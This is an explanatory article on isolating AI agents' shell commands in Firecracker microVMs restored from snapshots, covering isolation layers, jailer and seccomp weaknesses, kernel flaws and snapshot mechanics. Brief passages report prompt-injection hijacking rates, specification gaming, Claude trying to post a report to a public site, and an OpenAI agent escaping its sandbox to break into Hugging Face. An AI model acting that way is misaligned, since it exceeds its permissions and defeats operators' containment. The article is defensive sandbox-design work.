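# Running model-written shell commands in Firecracker microVMs restored from a snapshot: what is isolated and what is not

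## Why model-written commands are run in disposable virtual machines

Firecracker is an open-source program that creates and runs small virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software. It has its own operating system, and its programs run as if they had a whole machine, although many virtual machines may share one physical computer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, released Firecracker in 2018 and first used it to run customers' code side by side on shared hardware. Another large use is now running commands written by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Agents act largely by writing shell commands, the typed instructions with which a programmer operates a computer. Several companies run these commands in Firecracker virtual machines that start from a saved state and are discarded when the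 work ends.

### How an agent program works

A language model only produces text. A separate program, called the agent program (also "harness" or "scaffolding"), turns some of that text into actions. *Seven Years of Firecracker* (Brooker, 2025) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any action that the agent program offers the model. The shell is the most general tool, because almost anything a computer can do can be done with a shell command.

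*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the loop as a short algorithm. The agent program sends the model the task and the history so far. The model returns a shell command, an edit to a file, or a signal that it has finished. The agent program runs the command in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, adds the command and its output to the history, and prompts the model again. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a turn limit.

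In one run, a model had to predict molecular properties from compound names, without being told which software to fetch. It installed a chemistry package, which failed to load because of a version conflict. By its eighth turn it was installing Java, and by its eighteenth it was running a Java program that turns chemical names into structures.

The agent program can run inside or outside the virtual machine. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes cloud platforms that run it inside, together with the commands, while the model runs in a separate service. Other designs keep the agent program outside and send only the commands in. A command can usually read whatever is in the virtual machine with it, so running the agent program there can expose any passwords or access keys the program keeps there.

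### Why nobody reads the commands first

Many coding agents began by asking a person to approve each command. This safeguard scales badly because a long session can contain thousands of tool calls, according to Brooker, and a company may run thousands of agents at once. A fixed list of permitted commands does not solve the problem either. Unni (2026) points out in *Sandboxing AI agents* that there are far too many possible commands for anyone to sort into good and bad.

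The best data on human review comes from Anthropic, whose *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous commands. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share of dangerous commands blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

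The result may understate how well developers review commands on real projects, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic published it to justify replacing approval requests with an automated check. But developers would have to do far better than the testers for review to count as a barrier. They also start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with the requests switched off.

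The automated check, a second model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. That is better for security than having no check, although Unni objects that such a check is still a black box and no better than none. But because it lets through about one dangerous command in nine, it still needs another safeguard behind it.

### Four ways a command can do harm

The simplest reason is that a model can make an honest mistake. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude set out to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check stopped the deletions. Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that an attacker was involved.

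In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. The US standards agency NIST calls the result agent hijacking. The planted text can sit in a bug report, a log entry or a source file, as Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* notes. How often this works depends heavily on the model. In a July 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 such scenarios ten times each. With no approvals or checks in the way, 19% of the attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's newest models at the time. A company that rents out sandboxes has to plan for the models that are easier to hijack, because its customers choose which model to use.

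A command can also do exactly what the user wanted and still bring in malicious code. Installing a package can mean running a stranger's program, and agents install packages constantly. On July 11, 2026, somebody published a poisoned version of jscrambler, a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. According to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026), installation alone started a hidden program that collected cloud credentials, browser data and the configuration files of AI coding tools. Until that month, npm ran packages' installation scripts automatically. Version 12 runs them only if the user allows it, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced, though SC Media reports that the jscrambler attack got past npm's recent protections. Models can also make up package names, and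 *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists this among the dangers because an attacker can then offer malware under the made-up name.

Finally, a model may pursue its task in ways nobody permitted. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) counts this as a risk even for models that no attacker has tampered with, and mentions "specification gaming", in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. In a mild case from Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. It is hard to tell from outside whether that was a forbidden shortcut or a mistake. Prasakis cites a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent exploited a chain of flaws to leave its sandbox, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

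A sandbox does not have to distinguish between these cases. Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary whatever turned it hostile, and Vercel (2026), a web hosting company that sells sandboxes, assumes that code inside them is fully hostile and has complete control of the system it runs on. This is stricter than honest mistakes require, since they rarely involve an attempt to break out of the sandbox. But malware or a determined model might try to break out, so the sandbox has to be designed to withstand them.

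### What a command shares with the host

The kernel is the core of every operating system and controls memory, processes (running programs) and devices. A process can open a file or send data over the network only by making a request to the kernel, known as a system call.

When an agent program runs a command directly on a computer, the command runs with the same permissions as the user who started the agent. It can read or delete that user's documents and saved passwords.

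A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives their own files, process list and network connection, and whose memory and processor time it caps. Every system call from inside a container goes to the same kernel that serves everything else on the machine, so a flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls can let a process escape the container.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel. The system inside it is called the guest, and the physical machine with its operating system is called the host. The guest's processes make system calls to the guest's kernel, and the physical processor confines the guest to the memory the host has assigned to it. On Linux hosts, a part of the kernel named KVM controls the processor features that do this. A virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary program on the host, sets up the virtual machine and emulates its devices. Firecracker is a VMM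 that emulates very few devices, and such a stripped-down virtual machine is called a microVM.

Unni uses a two-instruction guest, which adds 2 and 2 and halts, to show how little leaves a virtual machine by default. The machine has no screen, disk or network, so the host can learn the answer only by inspecting the halted processor. Unni then adds an instruction that writes the answer to an emulated port. When the guest reaches that instruction, the processor interrupts it and passes control to the host's program, which handles the byte. A useful guest needs a disk and usually a network, so it needs more channels to the host, but each one leads to host software written to handle it.

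| | Run directly | In a container | In a microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | the host's | the host's | its own |
| Files | everything the user can open | a separate set, plus any folders the operator connects | a separate virtual disk, plus any storage the operator connects |
| The host's other processes | visible | hidden by the host's kernel | outside the guest altogether |
| Physical processor and memory | shared | shared | shared |
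| What has to fail before a command reaches the host | nothing | the host's kernel or the container's settings | the VMM, KVM or the processor |

Blocking system calls makes a container stricter but stops some software from working, which is a problem for an agent that may install anything. Brooker says a main attraction of virtualization is that it avoids this trade-off, because the guest's kernel can offer all its features without exposing more of the host. The traditional objection to virtual machines was that they start slowly. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* says a conventional virtual machine takes minutes to start and a container takes seconds. Unni gives tens of seconds for a cloud virtual machine and about an eighth of a second for a Firecracker microVM, which is fast enough for a service to start a new machine for every task.

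An attacker may still be able to escape a microVM. Vercel's *Understanding Sandboxes* states that the microVM boundary "prevents escapes", yet in August 2026 the company offered researchers up to $1 million in total for ways to break through its sandbox's defences. Prasakis agrees that containers isolate less well than microVMs, but leaves open how microVMs compare with policy-based tools such as Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, because the answer depends on the attacker one has in mind.

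### Restore, run, collect, discard

The operator first boots a microVM once, installs the software the work will need, and saves a snapshot, which is a copy of the machine's memory, processor and device state, and disk. When a task comes in, the service restores a new microVM from the snapshot with its programs already running. E2B's *How it works* gives a time of about 80 milliseconds for this step. The agent program repeatedly runs commands in the guest and returns their output to the model. When the task ends, a person or the agent program copies out the results worth keeping. The service then destroys the microVM, including every file and process the commands left in it, and starts the next task from the same snapshot.

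This cycle is meant to provide containment and a clean state. Containment means the commands cannot reach the host or anyone else's sandbox while they run. A clean state means nothing they change inside the machine carries over into the next run. AWS's *Lambda MicroVMs* page advertises both, saying that malicious code is kept away from other users and the host and that there is "no residual state between scans".

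Isolation and disposal depend on separate mechanisms, and either can fail alone. If a command escapes the microVM, destroying the microVM later does not undo what the command did on the host. If the operator reuses a microVM, a poisoned package can carry over to the next task even if nothing has ever escaped.

Hosting services commonly reuse a microVM or its saved files. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's agent-hosting service, keeps one microVM for a whole session of up to eight hours, so malware installed early in a session can remain until it ends. By default, Vercel saves a sandbox's files when it stops and restores them at the next start. Customers who don't want the old files must turn this off or create a new sandbox.

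Containment and clean-up also cover only the microVM itself. If Claude had been working in a microVM with credentials for Anthropic's training cluster, both could have worked perfectly and the training jobs would still have been lost.

### Who uses Firecracker for this

AWS sells microVM isolation in two forms. Lambda MicroVMs, launched in June 2026 for running "code generated by users or AI", gives the customer a whole virtual machine that starts from a snapshot. Its developer guide suggests it for AI sandboxes and for training and testing agents, with a fresh environment for every run. AgentCore hosts the customer's agent program and gives each user session its own microVM. AWS promises in *Use isolated sessions for agents* to terminate that microVM and sanitize its memory after the session, and Brooker, who works at AWS, confirms that Firecracker runs it. According to *What you need to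 know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026), both services have the same isolation boundary, but AgentCore restricts what the customer can do inside it. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* describes an AgentCore option without that boundary, which runs agents on rented servers in the customer's own account under a different security model.

According to *The AI Agent Cloud*, E2B, which specializes in sandboxes for agents, gives every session a Firecracker microVM that boots from a snapshot, and can fork up to 100 copies from one saved state. Vercel puts a container inside each Firecracker microVM for developers' convenience but does not treat it as a security boundary.

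Other services isolate commands differently. Modal offers both virtual machines and gVisor, a program that runs between a container and the host's kernel and handles most system calls itself. Kubernetes' *Build Agents in a Safer Environment* describes a sandbox project that lets the operator choose an isolation method, such as gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines.

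Vercel's description of the microVM as the standard way to run untrusted code for agents fits the hosted services named here. It fits programmers' own computers much less well. Prasakis found that most sandboxes there still rely on the host's kernel or on a programming language's own protections. Many people use no sandbox when they run agents on their own computers. In an informal survey that Prasakis ran mostly among personal contacts and fellow students, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox.

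## What stands between a command and the host

Suppose a model writes a command that downloads a table from a website and saves it as a file. The command needs a network connection and a disk, but a microVM's network card and disk exist only in software, so the host handles the network traffic and storage. Both requests pass through the guest's kernel, then the processor and KVM, then the Firecracker process, and then the host's kernel.

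### The guest's kernel and the processor

The download program first makes system calls to the guest's kernel to open a connection, create a file and write to it. The guest's kernel handles these calls without involving the host, and checks them as any Linux kernel would, for instance by looking up whether the user may write to the folder. MIT's *Containers and virtual machines* (2025), a set of lecture notes, explains that modern Intel and AMD processors have one mode for the host and another for the guest. The guest's kernel and its processes run in the guest mode, where the kernel can receive system calls and change its own memory map without a switch to the host.

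These checks protect the guest's users and files from one another, but not the host. Agents often need to run commands as root, the guest's administrator, to install software, and a command running as root can alter the guest's kernel. Every later layer therefore has to protect the host even when an attacker controls that kernel.

The processor confines a guest's kernel by translating its memory addresses twice. An ordinary program uses virtual addresses, which the processor converts to physical ones with a page table that the kernel maintains. In a guest, the processor then converts the result again, using a second table that has entries only for that guest's memory. The guest's kernel can rewrite its own page table, but it can't read or change the second one, so none of the addresses it can produce leads to the host's memory.

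MIT's notes conclude that the guest cannot escape "if the host configures things properly", but the host's configuration is sometimes wrong. KVM fills in the second table from a memory layout that Firecracker supplies. The release notes for Firecracker 1.16.0, from mid-2026, describe a bug in the feature that adds and removes memory while a guest runs. When Firecracker took memory back, it sometimes skipped the update to KVM, so the processor correctly enforced an out-of-date table and the guest could keep using memory that Firecracker counted as free. The release notes list this among ordinary fixes and mention no attack.

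When the guest does something that the processor can't complete alone, as when Unni's small guest wrote to its port, the processor saves the guest's registers, reloads the host's and passes control to KVM. This is called a VM exit. According to *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*, by Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues, KVM handles most exits itself and leaves those that concern input and output to Firecracker. The paper doesn't count KVM as part of Firecracker, because the Linux community develops it, but an operator still has to rely on it. KVM runs with the full powers of the host's kernel, so a serious mistake in it could give a guest control of the host even if Firecracker had no flaws.

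### The imitated devices

The guest's kernel has now turned the download into network packets and the saved file into data blocks for the disk. It next passes them to devices that Firecracker emulates.

Each microVM has its own Firecracker process on the host. According to Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, the process has three kinds of thread (parts of a program that run side by side). One thread receives the operator's instructions through a socket that only programs on the same machine can reach, and another emulates the devices. The remaining threads, one for each of the guest's processors, repeatedly call KVM to run the guest until something needs handling.

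The disk and the network card follow virtio, a standard for devices that exist only in virtual machines. The guest's kernel writes a queue of descriptors into its own memory, each giving the location and length of a piece of data, and then notifies the device. Firecracker reads the queue and carries out the requests. Because the guest wrote the descriptors, Firecracker has to check all the locations and lengths before using them.

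| Device | What the guest can send | Where it goes on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | requests to read or write numbered blocks | a file that the operator has chosen as the disk |
| Network card | packets with any content | a tap, a network interface that exists only in the host's kernel |
| Vsock, a direct line between guest and host | a stream of bytes | a local socket, and whatever program is listening there |
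| Serial console | text, one character at a time | Firecracker's output, often a log |

Firecracker receives the saved file only as block numbers and bytes. Only the guest's kernel interprets the file's name, folder and permissions. MIT's notes give this as a reason to offer the guest a disk instead of a shared folder. A file system has to support renaming, links and moving whole directories, and any of these operations could be implemented incorrectly. A disk only reads and writes fixed-size blocks, so the main check is whether the requested block lies within the disk. However, the guest and host can't conveniently share a single file while the guest runs.

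Firecracker passes the download's packets to the host's tap device mostly unchanged. It doesn't check whether the website is safe, so blocking unsafe sites is left to firewall rules outside the microVM.

The vsock needs more care from the operator than the table suggests. Some services use it to send commands to the guest and collect their output through the operator's own program on the host. Firecracker delivers the bytes but can't check whether they are safe for that program to process. If the program mishandles a malformed reply, a guest could attack it without exploiting a flaw in Firecracker.

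The 1.16.0 release notes give examples of missing checks. Before this release, a guest could request random numbers from an emulated device in a way that made Firecracker allocate more host memory than the guest had provided for the answer. Firecracker now limits each request to 64 KiB. An oversized descriptor in the device that reports the guest's memory use could also briefly stall Firecracker's main loop. The release added an optional limit on how fast a guest can write to the serial console. All of these concern a guest using up the host's resources, and none would have let a command run code on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a worse flaw, announced in April 2026, that might have allowed a command to do so, and it belongs with the other flaws that crossed the boundary.

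### What the designers promised in 2020, and what the project promises now

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the original design. AWS's engineers wanted the security of virtual machines without their usual overhead. They started from crosvm, Google's virtual machine monitor, and removed more than half of its code, according to the slides for their talk, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*.

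Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code. QEMU, the monitor that Linux users most often combine with KVM, had more than 1.4 million, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). The comparison is a fair measure of how much device code a guest can attack, but QEMU also supports desktop features that no cloud service needs, and neither figure includes KVM or the rest of the host's kernel.

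The other figures from that time are below. Colyer's *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of the paper, gives the start times and memory overheads. Amazon Science gives the microVM creation rate, and ;login: (2020), the magazine of the computing association USENIX, gives the number of microVMs per server.

| | Figure reported in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Time to boot a microVM | about 100 ms, or 150 ms including the instructions to Firecracker |
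| Memory overhead per microVM | about 3 MB, against 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU |
| MicroVMs created per second on one server | up to 150 |
| MicroVMs running on one high-end server | more than 8,000 |

Disk performance was the acknowledged weakness. The project later added a faster way to handle disk requests, which has had consequences for security.

Firecracker's current specification sets limits rather than reporting measurements. For a guest with two processors and 256 MiB of memory, Firecracker must start the guest's first process within 125 ms of receiving the start instruction, and the monitor's threads may use at most 5 MiB of memory beyond the guest's own. These limits apply to a microVM that boots from scratch, so they have little bearing on one restored from a snapshot.

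Firecracker's device list has grown since 2020. Amazon Science listed the PCI bus, the standard connection for devices in a PC, among the things Firecracker left out. Later versions can emulate one, and the flaw of April 2026 was in that code. The flaw was an out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes outside the memory it should be using. The designers chose the programming language Rust largely to prevent such errors. According to MIT's notes, Rust makes them unlikely except in code that programmers explicitly mark as unsafe. Having few devices and using a safe language still lower the risk, but both arguments are weaker than they seemed in 2020.

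Firecracker's threat model treats everything in the guest, including its kernel, as hostile from the moment the virtual processors start. The developers' slides from the 2019 KVM Forum show two security boundaries. The inner one is virtualization, and the outer one is a jail with a system call filter around the Firecracker process. The threat model doesn't depend on either boundary being perfect. The operator and the host's operating system are trusted, and the project's introduction to Firecracker warns that customers can share a host safely only if it is well configured.

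### The jail around the Firecracker process

An attacker who exploits a flaw in one of the emulated devices could take control of the Firecracker process. On an ordinary host, that process could read any file its user can read and make any system call to the host's kernel. The jailer, a companion program, removes most of this access before the guest starts.

According to Firecracker's documentation, the jailer starts as root because the later steps require root privileges. It closes any open files it has inherited, then copies the Firecracker program into a new folder for this microVM alone. Processes that run the same program file normally share one copy of it in memory, and the separate file prevents this. The jailer then makes the new folder the root of the process's file system, so the process can no longer open the host's other files by path. It creates two device files inside the folder,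 one for access to KVM and one for taps. Finally, it switches to an unprivileged user and replaces itself with Firecracker, leaving no helper process running as root.

Two Linux mechanisms that containers also use provide much of the remaining confinement. Namespaces can give the Firecracker process its own process list and network interfaces, and control groups cap its processor time and memory. The jailer can also limit the size of files the process creates and how many it can have open at once (2,048 by default).

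Much of the jailer's protection is optional, so processes that run in a jailer can have quite different degrees of protection. The jailer always gives the process its own file tree, but it sets up a separate process list only if the operator asks for one, joins a separate network namespace only if the operator names one, and applies the caps that the operator specifies. If an operator runs every microVM under the same unprivileged user, a captured process may have more power over its neighbours than it would under a separate user.

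The remaining part is the system call filter, which uses seccomp, a Linux feature that checks each system call against a list before the kernel carries it out. Firecracker has a separate filter for each kind of thread, permitting only the calls, and in some cases only the parameters, that the thread needs. It installs the filters for the device thread and the virtual processors just before the guest runs its first instruction. Release versions have the filters on by default, and test builds have none. An operator can switch them off, but the documentation says never to do this in production.

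Sources differ on how many system calls Firecracker may make. ;login: gave 24 in 2020, plus 30 ioctls, which are device-specific requests that all go through one system call. MIT's notes give 36. According to the same notes, a Docker container may make more than 300 of Linux's roughly 350 calls, and gVisor needs between 53 and 68.

A short allowlist can still be weak. UT Austin's lecture slides describe seccomp as an allowlist "for operations, not data", so a permitted write can still carry harmful content. antiTree (2026), in *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense*, objects more specifically that Firecracker's filter permits io_uring, a Linux feature that lets a program queue many operations and submit them together. The filter checks the submission but not the queued operations, some of which it would block if the process requested them directly. Firecracker needs io_uring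 only for its faster disk handling, which the project still labels a developer preview four years after introducing it.

antiTree concludes that the filter is "not effective" as a last defence and that most users would lose nothing if the project removed io_uring from the list. The second point is persuasive, since few operators have a reason to accept a risk for a feature they don't use. The first may go too far. Firecracker also tries to restrict its use of io_uring by other means, which antiTree considers ineffective without having examined them fully. And an operation that slips past the filter still runs inside the jail's file tree and with an unprivileged user's rights. antiTree reports no escape.

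An attacker in control of a properly jailed Firecracker process would have the guest's memory and disk, its network connection, the two device files and a limited set of host system calls. The attacker would not have the host's other files or root's powers, and couldn't see the host's other processes if the jail used a separate process list. Reaching another customer's microVM through software would require a second flaw, probably in the host's kernel or the jail. Leaks through the shared processor need no forbidden system call, and the jail does little to prevent them.

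### Two flaws in the jailer

The jailer has to run as root while it builds the jail, so bugs in it can be serious. Researchers and AWS found two in 2026, both involving symbolic links, which are files that point to other files.

AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) announced the first in January. When the jailer copied files into the jail, it could follow a link an attacker had put there and overwrite a file elsewhere on the host. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1386*, the attacker needed an account on the host and write permission on an existing jail folder, and the jailer had to be running as root. Firecracker 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 fixed the flaw.

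The second flaw affected only hosts with ARM processors, where the jailer writes processor information to a file in the jail and then makes the unprivileged user the file's owner. According to antiTree, neither step checked that it was changing the intended file, so a well-placed link could have redirected both. An Amazon developer patched this some months before September 2026. antiTree calls the patch "quiet" and considers the bug not very interesting because so much else would have to go wrong first.

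For model-written commands, that assessment seems right. The jailer finishes before the guest runs its first instruction, and a command inside the guest can't access the jail's folder. An attacker would already need some access on the host's side of the boundary. But the jail is meant to contain an attacker who has that access, and on an affected host it could have let them take control of the whole machine.

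### What a separate kernel adds

The host's kernel enforces the jail, as it does a container's isolation, but a command in a microVM can't make system calls to that kernel unless it first takes over the Firecracker process. Two Linux flaws in the spring of 2026 showed how much this difference can matter.

Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the first, Copy Fail, with AI-assisted analysis (University of Toronto, *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape*, 2026). Theori published it on April 29. The flaw had existed since 2017 in the part of the kernel that offers encryption to programs. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in what is called the page cache. Copy Fail let an ordinary user change the cached copy of any file they were allowed to read, four bytes at a time. By changing a trusted program this way, the user could become root.

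All containers on a host share its page cache, so a change one container makes there affects the others and the host. UCLA (2026) warned that a compromised container could escape to the host. The file on disk stays the same, so a tool checking files for tampering finds nothing. Schneier, in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, called the vulnerability "the worst Linux vulnerability in years" and noted that the default system-call filter in Kubernetes, the most common software for managing containers, did not block it. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) was reporting by May 1 that a working exploit was in circulation. Linux developers fixed the kernel, and operators who couldn't update at once could disable the faulty component.

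On May 7 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, which combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code to change the page cache in a similar way. According to Edera's *Dirty Frag*, the attack gave an ordinary user root on most major Linux distributions in their default configurations. Kim's report included a working demonstration, and the University of Toronto warned that no official patches existed at the time. The University of Cologne reported in *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag")* that systems were still vulnerable even if the component behind Copy Fail had been disabled.

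InfoQ (2026) listed AI sandboxes that run model-written commands in containers among the systems at risk, and noted that namespaces don't stop either flaw. A model that could run commands in a container on an unpatched host could have exploited either one without any special access.

In a microVM, the same attack changes the guest's own page cache, which is part of the guest's memory. A command could become root in the guest and break out of any container there, such as the ones in Vercel's microVMs. The attacker would still need a flaw in Firecracker, KVM or the processor to reach the host.

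This reasoning is sound, but the evidence behind it is thinner than the confident announcements suggest. The day after Theori's disclosure, Srnka (2026), E2B's head of engineering, argued in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that the company's customers were safe because each sandbox has its own kernel and E2B had never included the faulty component in the kernels it builds. The post reports no test of the attack. The second reason also applies only to Copy Fail, because Dirty Frag uses different parts of the kernel.

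Kemerer and Sarvepalli provide independent support in their notice on Copy Fail for the CERT Coordination Center, a US organization that handles reports of software flaws. They state that an attacker can't use the bug directly to get from a guest to the host, and that virtual machines and microVMs contain the damage. They too argue from how the systems work and describe no experiment.

According to MIT's notes, researchers find new ways to become root through the Linux kernel every year, but discover escapes from virtual machines less than once a year. The second estimate looks optimistic given the flaw that AWS announced in April 2026. Operators of microVMs also can't ignore kernel flaws like these two, because their hosts run Linux as well. An attacker who took over a Firecracker process would find an unpatched host kernel much easier to attack than a patched one.

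## How a virtual machine is saved, restored and thrown away

A command that downloads a table changes the guest in ways that nobody records. It writes a new file to the disk, the guest's kernel keeps parts of that file in memory, and an installation script may have altered settings or left a process running. Hosted services generally discard the microVM without checking for such changes.

Linux can duplicate an ordinary process almost instantly because the copy can share the original's memory. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on serving snapshots to many machines, explains that this doesn't work for microVMs because the host has to create new KVM objects, virtual processors, a disk and a network card for each one. Restoring a snapshot therefore remains the main way to start a microVM quickly.

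### Taking a snapshot

The operator first decides when to take the snapshot. Brooker (2022) mentions three possible points: after the guest boots, after a language runtime such as Python's has started, and after the customer's own program has loaded. A later snapshot saves more work at each start but suits fewer tasks. The operator can also layer snapshots, storing in each only what changed since the previous one.

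For Lambda MicroVMs, AWS takes the snapshot when it finishes building the customer's image. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the snapshot includes the memory of all running processes, the files on the disk and any open network connections. The connections may be dead when a new machine starts, so programs have to check them and reconnect. Programs also shouldn't generate secrets or random values during the build, since every machine started from the snapshot would share them.

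When the guest is ready, the operator's software tells Firecracker to pause it, which stops the virtual processors. The pause is necessary because the guest's state is spread across its memory and the devices on the host. No program can read all of it at once, so it must not change while it is being read. The crosvm document *Architecture* makes this point about crosvm, the Google monitor from which Firecracker descends.

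Firecracker then writes two files. One is small and holds the state of the virtual processors, KVM and the emulated devices. The other holds the guest's memory, and its size depends on the kind of snapshot.

A full snapshot contains all of the guest's memory, so a guest with 8 GiB produces an 8 GiB file even if its programs have used little of it. Unless Firecracker has been tracking changes, writing the file also makes the host supply memory for parts the guest has never touched. Roy's *fix(doc): Improve accurancy of snapshot documentation* added this warning and removed an incorrect claim that taking a snapshot doesn't affect the running guest. Taking a snapshot resets the vsock, so an agent program that sends its commands over it has to reconnect every time.

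A diff snapshot contains only the parts of memory that changed since the previous snapshot. According to Firecracker's documentation, KVM can track these changes, which uses some processor time. An operator can't start a microVM from a diff alone. The operator first copies the changes over the earlier memory file, merging multiple diffs in the order Firecracker made them, and then starts the microVM from the merged file and the state file from the last diff.

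Firecracker 1.15.0 fixed a bug that corrupted the memory files of diff snapshots for any guest with more than 3 GiB of memory on an Intel or AMD processor. An agent that compiles code or runs a browser can easily need that much.

Firecracker leaves copying the disk to the operator, who does it last. libvirt is a widely used tool for managing virtual machines, and its *Snapshots* documentation gives an order for disks that libvirt doesn't control: save the memory, keep the machine paused, and then copy the disk. The guest can run again once the copy is complete.

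According to the release notes for Firecracker 0.25.0, taking a snapshot flushes the virtual machine's disk files to storage. The later documentation guarantees only that the data has reached the host's file system, which may still be holding some of it in memory. Copying a disk file through that file system captures the latest data either way, but copying the underlying storage directly might miss some of it.

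### Why the disk and memory have to match

Besides its page cache, the guest's kernel keeps a record in memory of which disk blocks are free. If an operator saves the memory, lets the guest run for another minute and then copies the disk, a microVM restored from this pair has a kernel whose records are a minute older than its disk. The kernel may treat the blocks of a file created during that minute as free and overwrite them, and nobody may notice until much later.

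*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with running programs when an agent's sandbox is only partly restored. If only the files are restored, a running process still has contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. If only the process is restored, it continues working with files that have changed since it was saved.

An operator can avoid both problems by saving the disk and memory during the same pause and never using one without the other. They can also save only the disk and boot a new guest from it. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system for training software engineering agents that does this after every turn. The system's agent program waits for each command to finish and forbids background processes, so everything one turn passes to the next is on the disk. Each save stores only the disk blocks that changed during the turn.

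*TenonAgent* (2026) gives similar conditions for taking a sandbox down between commands. The conversation must be stored outside the sandbox, each command must run as a new process, and any files that later commands need must be in designated folders. All the command's processes must also have ended. If a task needs a background server, the system keeps the sandbox running.

Vercel's snapshots also contain only the disk. Its engineers concentrated on reliability at first, and a quarter of restores took more than 40 seconds. Vercel then did more of the work in parallel and kept copies nearby, after which three quarters of restores took less than one second.

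Saving only the disk loses every running program, including an open Python session with hours of results in it. It has a small security benefit because malware that exists only in memory disappears, though malware that has written itself to the disk can start again with the new guest.

### Restoring a snapshot

To restore a full snapshot, the service starts a new Firecracker process in its own jail and tells it to load the saved state. The disk files, the tap and the vsock's socket must already be where the original process had them.

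To restore the guest's memory, Firecracker maps the memory file through the host's kernel, which links each page of that memory (usually 4 KiB) to the matching part of the file without loading it. When the guest first reads a page, the processor finds no entry for it in the second page table, the one that confines the guest. This causes a page fault, and the host's kernel fetches the page from the file.

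The page then stays in the host's page cache, where other microVMs restored from the same snapshot, called clones, can also use it. When a clone first writes to a page, the kernel gives it a private copy and leaves the original unchanged. This technique, copy-on-write, lets clones share the pages they haven't changed. The operator must keep the memory file unchanged while any clone is running, because clones continue to read from it and an edit would corrupt their memory.

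Mapping makes a restore fast, but it postpones much of the work. Ustiugov (2021) measured the resulting delay for cloud functions, short programs that a provider runs on request. A function restored from a Firecracker snapshot took 95% longer to run, on average, than one already in memory, because its pages came from the disk one at a time. Functions tended to use the same pages on every run, so a system called REAP recorded those pages and loaded them in advance, which cut the delay in starting from a snapshot by a factor of 3.7.

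FaaSnap, which Ao, Porter and Voelker published in 2022, also reduces page faults after a restore. Brooker noted the same year that predicting which pages a guest will need is hard in general, but much easier when an operator can learn from many clones. For agents, learning from clones probably helps most in the first moments after a restore, because clones do nearly the same things then but can run completely different commands later.

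Firecracker can also let another program on the host handle page faults, using a Linux feature called userfaultfd. This program can fetch pages from a remote server or unpack compressed ones, so the host doesn't need the whole memory file before the guest starts. But if the program crashes, the microVM hangs at its next page fault, according to Firecracker's *Handling page faults on snapshot resume*.

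A page-fault program can also prevent clones from sharing memory. *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* (Unni, 2026) describes this problem in a system built to keep thousands of agent sessions. The simplest way to supply a missing page is to copy it into the microVM that needs it, but then every clone has a private copy even of pages it only reads. The system therefore keeps one shared copy of the original memory on each host, links unchanged pages to it, and separately copies only the pages that differ.

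Each clone also needs a writable disk. Copying a 40 GiB disk for every agent would be wasteful, so operators usually give each clone an empty disk layer on top of a shared original. The clone's writes go into the layer, and its reads come from the layer if it has changed that part of the disk, and otherwise from the original.

In Unni's system, the original disk consists of 16 MiB chunks, and a new sandbox receives only a list of the chunks it needs. Changing any part of a chunk creates a private copy of the whole chunk, so a session that alters twenty chunks adds at most 320 MiB of stored data, even if its disk appears to hold 128 GiB.

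All clones start with the same network address and need a tap with the same name, so the network has to be fixed separately. Firecracker's *Network Connectivity for Clones* solves this by giving each clone its own network namespace on the host, where the tap can keep its old name. The host replaces the shared address with a unique one whenever a packet leaves and reverses the change when a reply arrives.

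Firecracker's developers tested this with 1,000 microVMs on one server, 100 of which were sending or receiving traffic. It added 10 to 20 microseconds to a round trip of about 0.3 milliseconds, and average throughput was virtually the same. Connections open when the operator took the snapshot may still break.

The microVM stays paused after loading until the service resumes it. Its clock continues from the time of the snapshot, so something in the guest has to set it to the current time.

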